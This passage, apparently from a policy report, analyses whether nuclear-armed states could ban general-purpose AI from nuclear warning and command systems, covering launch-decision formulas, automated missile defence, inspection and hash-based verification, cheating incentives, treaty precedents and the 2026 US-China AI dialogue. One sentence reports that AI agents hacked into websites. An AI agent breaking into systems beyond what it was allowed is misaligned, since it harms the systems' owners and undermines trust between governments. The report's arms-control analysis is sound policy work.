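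It also leaves out the steps between waiting and launching. Starting bomber engines on a 1 per cent chance of attack may be sensible, since crews can switch them off. But even reversible steps carry some risk. When reporters asked after the June 1980 alarms, a US defence official would not rule out a chain reaction in which Soviet officers saw an American alert on their own warning systems and responded in kind.

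### Which states would pay most

A treaty that slowed down warning and briefing would disadvantage some nuclear-armed states more than others. The disadvantage would be greatest for states that could lose most of their ability to retaliate in a first attack.

| Condition | Why waiting costs more | What would help besides faster AI |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles in silos the enemy can locate | They may not survive to fire later | Mobile launchers or more submarines |
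| Few submarines at sea | The state has little else to retaliate with | More patrols and quieter submarines |
| Leaders in a few known places | Nobody may be left to give the order | Spare command posts and a clear line of succession |
| A nuclear-armed neighbour | Missiles land before officers can finish their checks | Forces that can absorb an attack, and notice of missile tests |

Britain, whose nuclear weapons are all on submarines, would lose little by waiting. Russia has more to fear for its silos and leaders, which is why the Soviet Union built Perimeter. Russia's warning time depends heavily on satellites. On Forden and colleagues' figures, losing the satellites would cut it from about 30 minutes to 15, a much bigger change than any AI could make.

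India and Pakistan have the least time. New Delhi and Islamabad are about 700 kilometres apart. If we ignore air resistance, the curve of the earth and the time the engine burns, a missile launched at 45 degrees takes √(2R/g) seconds to travel a distance R, where g is 9.8 metres per second squared. For 700 kilometres this is about 380 seconds, or a little over six minutes, and at that point in Blair's timeline American staff would still be connecting the president's advisers.

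Faster software could not make up for this. Even if an AI assessed the attack instantly and the leader decided at once, a launch process as long as the American one would take about five of the six minutes. And if India still stores its warheads apart from their delivery systems, as the Union of Concerned Scientists reported in 2016, it can't launch on warning whatever software it uses. India would then lose less by giving up general-purpose AI in its warning system than its location suggests.

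The greater danger for both countries is a false alarm during a war like their four-day conflict in 2025. If one of them expected to lose so much by waiting that D was as large as F, prompt launch would be the better choice whenever p exceeded 50 per cent. In the invented example, a single confirmation in peacetime raises p to only 1 per cent, so waiting is better. In a war, with a starting chance of 1 in 100, the same confirmation raises p to 91 per cent, and launching becomes the better choice under the formula. With only six minutes, there may be no time for a second check, so a leader in this position has the strongest reason to want a fast answer from AI and the least chance of discovering that it is wrong.

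Keeping weapons off alert would remove some of this pressure, and so would giving each side more confidence that its forces could survive. Jordan Schneider, the host of ChinaTalk, suggests that AI may do the most good before a nuclear war begins, by preventing mistakes in peacetime or during a period of heightened warning.

A treaty might still have to offer something to states with little warning time. It could require the parties to share data on missile launches, so that each side has evidence that does not depend on its own software, or to keep short-range missiles away from a shared border. Either would give a government more than the minute or two it might lose by banning general-purpose AI.

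### Defences that work in seconds

Missile defence is different, because even a president with perfect information couldn't approve each interceptor in time. In Emil Michael's example of a hypersonic missile attack, the military had 90 seconds to respond. A missile flying at five times the speed of sound covers about 150 kilometres in that time.

The break-even formula supports much more automation for interceptors. F is now the harm from firing an interceptor by mistake, and D is the added damage from letting a real warhead through. If F is one-thousandth of D, firing is justified whenever p exceeds about 0.1 per cent. In the invented example, a single confirmation puts p at 1 per cent, which is high enough to justify firing an interceptor but far too low to justify a nuclear launch.

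This reasoning holds only if a mistaken interception does little harm. Destroying a rival's satellite or a passenger aircraft would be far worse than wasting an interceptor. An enemy could also send decoys to make the defence use up its interceptors. Officers should therefore switch on automatic fire only for a stated area and period, and the program should fire only at objects on course for something it is protecting. Specialised software can follow these rules, and engineers can test it against simulated attacks.

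The missile-defence program's firing also shouldn't count towards a decision to retaliate with nuclear weapons. It is poor evidence of a real attack, because the program may fire when an attack is very unlikely. If the warning centre were told that interceptors were in flight, officers might take this as a second confirmation, even though the program had relied on the same satellite as they had.

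Network defence can also require a response within seconds, since a hostile program may spread before an officer has read the first alert. Some automatic responses are easy to specify and test, such as blocking an address, isolating one office computer or moving traffic to a backup. NORAD added programs after June 1980 to check that outgoing warning messages matched the data behind them. After the second alarm, it switched to an existing backup computer with completely different hardware and software. A bounded program could make the same switch as soon as a message failed the check.

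The link that carries launch orders needs more caution, because cutting it by mistake could block an order to stop. A program could automatically move the link's messages to a backup route, but an officer should decide whether to disconnect the link.

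## Whether compliance could be checked and would last

A government that kept general-purpose AI out of its warning centres would want to know whether its rivals had done the same. Lin doubts that anyone could verify such a ban, and the technical obstacles are reason to share his doubt. This matters less if a state would gain little by cheating. States have accepted imperfect checks before when minor violations would have done little harm.

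### Why software is harder to check than missiles

When the United States and the Soviet Union first limited their long-range missiles in 1972, they relied mainly on satellites to check each other. A missile silo takes months to build and stays where it is. A country would also need many hidden silos to change the military balance, so a check that missed one or two was good enough.

Satellite images can't show whether a warning centre's computers run fixed rules or a language model, and a single copy of the model is enough to mislead a president.

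Inspectors inside the command centre could learn more, but to be sure of compliance they would have to see the code, the data and the network connections, and an enemy could use the same knowledge to deceive or disable the system. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) describes this as a general obstacle: the openness that would reassure a rival may also expose weaknesses in a state's own forces. The problem is worse for command systems than for missiles. An enemy who knows how many missiles a country has must still destroy them, whereas finding a flaw in the command network might let it stop many of them at once.

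Even a perfect inspection would show only what the computers were running that day. A language model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes if each weight occupies two bytes, and engineers can compress it to about 35 gigabytes. A technician could carry that on a memory card and install it after the inspectors had left.

Even an honest state couldn't prove that none of its systems contained a language model. The United States has an estimated 204 NC3 systems, and a rival could always claim that a model was in one the inspectors hadn't visited. An agreement that nobody could check might therefore add to suspicion.

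The understanding that Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen appeared in no written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

### What partial checks could show

No available method would catch every violation. Several would catch some of them, or at least make cheating more trouble.

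Governments could begin by publishing the rules their officers must follow. Publication reveals few secrets, and a government can keep exceptions in a classified annex. The main benefit is that auditors and legislators at home can hold officers to a written rule. Outsiders can also compare the rule with what the armed forces buy. Saalman identified a Chinese military unit's order for an AI platform, and a state that had given up language models would have to hide such orders or explain them.

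In a yearly declaration of AI uses, like the one in the sketch treaty, each state would tell its rivals which functions depend on software and what type of software they use. A state could cheat by leaving out a program or describing a language model as a "text filter", though an intercepted message about the "text filter" might expose the lie. The declaration should leave out product names and locations so that an enemy can't use it to choose which programs to attack.

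Foreign observers could also watch a warning crew respond to a simulated attack with all outside networks switched off. This would show whether the crew can do its job without a language model, but not whether it normally does, since the crew could rehearse for the visit and go back to the model the next day. If the observers wrote the scenario, however, officers who depended on the model would probably struggle. The host could protect its real procedures by using a training centre and false codes, but observers would still learn roughly how fast the crew works, which would be useful to anyone planning a surprise attack.

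Checking the connections around the strategic core would be more informative, and inspectors could do it without reading any code. They could confirm that a one-way link carries data in only one direction. They could also look for the specialised chips and cooling equipment that large models need. The 70-billion-weight model needs a powerful server, but a model with 3 billion weights can be as small as 1.5 gigabytes and run on a phone. A hardware search would therefore tend to find the most capable models and miss the small ones. The check on connections could be defeated by a hidden cable, and it would show inspectors where the real cables run.

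Inspections of a command centre could limit what inspectors learn, as New START inspections did. At a missile base, New START inspectors chose a missile and counted its warheads, while covers hid the warheads' design. At a command centre, inspectors could choose one room or cable route and examine only that, with the screens and labels covered.

New START allowed up to 18 inspections a year. Suppose inspectors chose 18 of the 204 American systems at random, and the United States had hidden language models in five of them. The chance that the inspectors would visit at least one of the five is

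1 − (186/204 × 185/203 × 184/202 × 183/201 × 182/200),

or about 37 per cent. If the operators could hide the model nine times out of ten before inspectors reached it, the chance of catching them would fall to about 4 per cent. Surprise would therefore matter more than the number of visits, yet surprise visits to a nuclear command post are what governments would resist most.

Cryptographic fingerprints would let inspectors check software without reading it. A fingerprint, or hash, is a short number that a standard formula calculates from a file. Changing one character of the file gives a different number, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the number. A state could give its treaty partners the fingerprint of every approved program. Inspectors would calculate the fingerprint of the program on a warning computer and compare the two. With a common 256-bit formula, the chance of a different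 file matching by accident is about 1 in 10⁷⁷. If the program were publicly available, a rival could recognise it by its fingerprint, so the state would first have to add a secret random number to the file.

A matching fingerprint shows only that the file is the one the state declared. That file could be a language model, so someone would still have to establish that it is a bounded system. A doctored computer could also display the right fingerprint while running a different program. To rule that out, inspectors would need to connect their own equipment, which no military is likely to allow on a live warning system.

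States could partly solve this problem by delaying disclosure. When a military retired a program, perhaps after ten years, it would show the code to its treaty partners, who would check that it matched the old fingerprint. This would come far too late to stop a violation, and a state could refuse to show the code. But an official who approved a false declaration would know that someone might discover it later.

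The remaining source of information is the people who work on the systems. A treaty could require each government to protect staff who report violations to an agreed body. An insider may know what no inspector could find, but would have to reveal secrets to prove it. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician who gave a British newspaper details of Israel's nuclear weapons programme in 1986, spent 18 years in prison. A government could also tell most staff nothing about the software they use. Legal protection would be more reliable in countries with independent courts, so violations by those countries would be more likely to be reported.

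Together, these methods would be most useful against a large, lasting violation, such as a language model used routinely in several warning centres. Such a system would require contracts, servers and training courses, and hundreds of people would know about it. The methods would probably all fail to detect one officer using a small model on a laptop.

### Would cheating pay?

Let G be what a state gains by secretly using a forbidden model, R the added danger to its own command system, q the chance that others catch it, and L what it loses if they do. Cheating pays only if

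G > R + qL.

A hidden missile poses little risk to the country that owns it, so missile treaties had to deter cheating by making detection likely or its consequences severe. Secretly installing a language model in a warning centre could be much riskier for a country, because the model's mistakes could lead that country to start a nuclear war. If that risk outweighs what the country would gain by cheating, it has no reason to cheat even if nobody is checking.

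Invented figures show how much inspection might be needed. If G is 10 and R is 15, the state complies out of self-interest. If a crisis then makes fast analysis more valuable and raises G to 20, qL has to exceed 5 to prevent cheating. If L is 100, the chance of detection has to be more than 5 per cent. The inspections in the earlier example would easily exceed that if they came as a surprise, but not if operators could usually hide the model in time.

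A violation would also harm the other side less than a hidden missile would. A secret language model in a Chinese warning centre would make a mistaken Chinese launch more likely, which is a serious danger to the United States, but it would not help China destroy American submarines. Washington couldn't reduce the danger of a mistaken launch by putting a similar model in its own warning centre. It would do better to demand an explanation and make sure its forces could wait out a false alarm.

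This argument depends on each government agreeing that R is large. A commander who trusts the model will see only the gain. He may think his country has fixed the faults that make other countries' models dangerous, and he might be right. If models become reliable enough, the natural incentive to obey the ban will weaken, and governments will conclude at different times that the models are reliable enough to use.

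G also differs between states. A government that fears losing its leaders or missiles within minutes may accept a more dangerous command system if it is faster. It will consider the harm to its own country from a mistaken launch, but may give little weight to the harm to the country it hits. So the precautions a state chooses for itself could leave the risk higher than its rivals would accept.

The most likely violation may come from someone acting without a government decision, such as an analyst who pastes a chatbot's summary into a warning report. This saves the analyst an hour of work but endangers the whole country, and the leadership might not know about it, as Shanahan warns. The government therefore has good reason to look for such violations, and its auditors can inspect code that it would never show to foreigners. A treaty that required each party to audit its systems every year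 would help with this problem even if the results stayed secret.

Automated retaliation is an exception for another reason. In the scenario that Schwartz and Horowitz tested, a government automates its nuclear launch to make a threat believable, and this works only if the enemy knows about the automation. A state that wanted this advantage would have to break the agreement openly or leave it first, so better inspections would make little difference.

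### What older agreements got right and wrong

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between the American and Soviet leaders took hours to arrive, so in 1963 the two governments set up a direct teleprinter line between Washington and Moscow. The hotline limited no weapons and needed no inspectors. They chose text over speech to avoid mistakes in interpretation, and each side wrote in its own language. Operators sent test messages every hour. During the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, President Johnson used the line to tell Moscow that American aircraft were flying to help a damaged US ship, the Liberty, so that the Soviet Union would not mistake their purpose. An AI hotline would need the same regular practice and would similarly need to let each side explain a specific movement quickly.

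The two countries' 1971 agreement on reducing the risk of nuclear war set out when to send such a message. Each had to notify the other at once of an accident or unauthorised act that might detonate a nuclear weapon. Each also had to report unidentified objects on its missile-warning systems, or signs of interference with them, if these could create a risk of nuclear war. The agreement had no inspections, but both governments wanted the warnings, and a government that stayed silent after an accident would have increased the danger to itself. Negotiators of an AI agreement could extend the list to a warning computer that has produced false data or an AI agent that has entered the other side's command network.

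The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty is the closest precedent for a limit on what equipment can do. Its negotiators wanted to stop each side from defending its whole territory against missiles, but a large radar can support such a defense or provide early warning. Satellites couldn't show which purpose a radar served, so the negotiators regulated its position. New early-warning radars had to be on the edge of the country and face outward, which made them less useful for guiding interceptors.

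The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only along the edges of a country's territory, facing outward. In 1983, American satellites found a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia. The Soviet Union said it was for tracking spacecraft, and admitted only in 1989 that it violated the treaty. The rule on location had worked, since everyone could see where the radar was, but the dispute over its purpose took six years to settle. Negotiators of an AI agreement should therefore prefer rules about visible features, such as one-way cables and listed input formats, to a rule about whether a program is "general-purpose". They can't make software as visible as a radar, but disputes about a cable are easier to settle than disputes about whether a program is general-purpose.

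Scharre and Lamberth drew broader conclusions from a survey that runs from ancient prohibitions to modern treaties. They write that restraint is rare and depends first on whether states want it, which they describe as a balance between a weapon's military value and its "horribleness", meaning its cruelty, indiscriminate harm and danger of upsetting political or military stability. It also depends on four practical conditions. The table applies all six factors to the exclusion treaty, and the judgements in the last column are this report's own.

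| Factor | What helps an agreement | The exclusion treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Military value | The weapon gives no decisive or unique advantage | Good for sensor processing, where bounded software can do the job; weaker for planning and briefing |
| Horribleness | States fear the weapon's effects | Good if leaders believe AI could cause an accidental nuclear war, though none has yet happened |
| Clarity | Everyone knows what the rule forbids | Poor for "general-purpose AI", better for listed inputs and outputs |
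| Ability to comply | Forces can follow the rule under wartime conditions | Good for launch orders, poor for urgent intelligence summaries |
| Verification | States can see enough of what others do | Poor |
| Number of states | Few have to agree | Good, since only nine have nuclear weapons |

Scharre and Lamberth call military value the most important influence on whether states want restraint. They also cite the legal scholar Sean Watts, who found that weapons already in wide use tend to be hard to regulate. His finding is another reason to negotiate before language models become routine in command posts.

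In the early twentieth century, states tried to limit submarine warfare and the bombing of cities. They held back at first when war came, but the limits soon collapsed because crews found them hard to follow. The sketch treaty's rule that an officer must check every AI summary against its sources could fail in the same way, because staff in a hurry will probably skip the check. A rule that barred such summaries from the most urgent reports would be stricter but easier to follow.

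The survey also gives reciprocity a large role, since armies in wartime often hold back for fear that the enemy will respond in kind. That fear would do little to prevent violations involving hidden software, because a state can't retaliate for a violation it hasn't discovered, and retaliating with its own unreliable model would mainly endanger itself. Compliance would have to depend mostly on each state's own interest in a safe command system, and less on fear of reprisal than it does in other agreements.

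### The US-China dialogue so far

In September 2026 the United States and China held their first AI dialogue within their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) reports that Bessent and China's vice premier, He Lifeng, led it. During Xi's state visit to Washington later that month, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue in November and set up a channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

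The two governments published different names for the dialogue. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House as announcing a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, while China's State Council called it an "AI Dialogue". The difference does no harm here because everyone knows what both names mean. But if a treaty banned one type of AI and the two sides used different terms for it, each could claim to be complying with a different rule.

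Neither statement defined an "incident". The investor Stephen Wu, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether the word would cover a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who would answer at each end. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, cited in the same article, pointed to OpenAI's admission that its agents had hacked into websites. He wrote that if such agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how one government would convince the other that it had not ordered an attack.

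On 10 November, Bessent described the channel as a way for either side to give prompt warning of serious AI incidents. He also expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Shared testing methods could help an exclusion treaty, because the parties would need a common way to decide whether a program was bounded. But a week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that it was still unclear who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

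The Shenzhen meeting on 19 November added little that anyone could check. Besides the unwritten understanding on military decisions, the two sides promised more cooperation on AI and an action plan for "strategic stability", according to the Chinese account in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. United Daily News had reported that the next round of the AI dialogue would take place on 27 November, but it is unclear what, if anything, it produced.

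Holding the dialogue within the trade consultations is a weakness. Bessent and He can speak for their leaders on chips and tariffs, but neither runs a warning centre. A trade dispute could also interrupt the talks. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on Chinese access to advanced chips, and China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. The trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, though the presidents were expected to meet again in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

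Chinese and US military officers have separate channels that would suit nuclear incidents better. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports that their working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and that their navies held safety talks in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November. In the naval talks, officers review each year how both sides have followed agreed rules for encounters between their ships and aircraft. They could review AI incidents in the same way, going through each false alarm or unexplained intrusion. The AI channel should at least connect to the officers who would have to decide whether a strange signal was an attack.

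A hotline can't verify a ban, because the official who answers may lie or may not know. Carla Freeman has also warned that Chinese officials may not answer at all in a crisis. But even an incomplete answer could help if the official told the other side to wait for a second check. The two sides wouldn't first have to agree on which software to forbid, so the hotline is worth finishing even if an arms control treaty for AI is, as the Brookings fellow Kyle Chan told AFP, "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

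### States outside the accord

Russia joined the United States and China for a summit in Shenzhen the same day. The leaders promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'* notes that their declaration had no deadline, negotiating format or commitment to a treaty. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with it, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

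China has consistently refused three-way talks with the United States and Russia on reducing nuclear weapons because its arsenal is much smaller than theirs. That objection applies less to a rule on command software, which would not require anyone to count or give up warheads. AI could be an easier subject for the promised dialogue than arms reductions. China might still object to inspections, since a state with fewer weapons has more to lose if a rival learns where they are or how it controls them.

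Suppose the United States and China signed an agreement and Russia stayed out. If Russia put a language model in its warning centres, the risk of a mistaken Russian launch might rise, but American and Chinese warning systems would be as safe as before. The signatories would have a reason to press Russia to join, but little reason to abandon the agreement. A limit on missiles is different, because an outsider that keeps building can overtake the signatories.

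The comparison would change if a country outside the agreement gained a real military advantage from AI, for example by using it to find submarines. Members would then want to respond, but adding a language model to the president's briefing would be a poor way to do so. They could protect their submarines without changing the ban.

Members should also promise not to supply general-purpose AI for anyone else's strategic core. Otherwise, an American company could build a system for a British command post, or a Chinese company could build one for Pakistan, while the American and Chinese governments kept their promises at home. Non-members could still use the incident channel, since a false alarm in Pakistan or Russia would be just as urgent whether or not its government had signed.

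### How an agreement might end

Even an agreement that works can fail if a government leaves it. In December 2001 the United States gave six months' notice that it was withdrawing from the ABM Treaty, because it wanted missile defences that the treaty prohibited. The withdrawal was lawful, and no inspection could have prevented it.

Leaving out a withdrawal clause wouldn't solve the problem. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, states generally can't withdraw from a treaty that lacks one unless the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the treaty's nature implies a right to it. But he argues that a government that feels trapped is more likely to violate the agreement. When the other parties can't see the software, a secret violation would be worse than an open withdrawal, because they would keep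 relying on an agreement that had already been broken.

Finke recommends a four-month notice period for withdrawing from an agreement that limits the computing power used to train AI. That is shorter than most of the notice periods in a study of 86 international agreements. He chose four months because the fastest construction of a large data centre so far took about that long, and members must be able to leave in time to stay ahead of an outsider that starts building one. Nuclear command involves no comparable race, so the sketch treaty can keep its longer notice period of twelve months.

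Some treaties, including the ABM Treaty and the NPT, let a state withdraw only if it cites extraordinary events. The government must explain itself, but other states can still dispute whether its reasons are good enough. Finke notes that the United Nations does not recognise North Korea's withdrawal from the NPT as legitimate. An AI agreement could reduce such disputes by listing a few acceptable reasons, such as another member's proven violation.

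A more hopeful reason to end a ban would be that the technology had become safe. None of the treaties Finke surveyed, including nuclear, biological and environmental agreements, has a specific condition that would end it for everyone. He describes a trade-off in writing one. A fixed date is easy to verify but doesn't show whether the danger has passed. A safety test would address the danger directly, but the parties could argue about the result, and companies wanting to sell the software would have an incentive to tailor it to the test.

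Finke recommends a fixed period during which a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing the limits. For nuclear command, the parties could give this job to a standing group of engineers and warning officers. The group could work in private because the subject is so secret, as the ABM Treaty's joint commission did when it handled compliance questions. It could test language models on invented warning data and past false alarms, without access to either side's real systems, and report before each two-yearly review.

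The group's hardest task would be to judge failures too rare to show up in its tests. A party that still had doubts could keep the ban in place under the sketch's unanimity rule. But the others could leave on a year's notice, so the doubtful party would have to decide whether a limited exception was better than no agreement.
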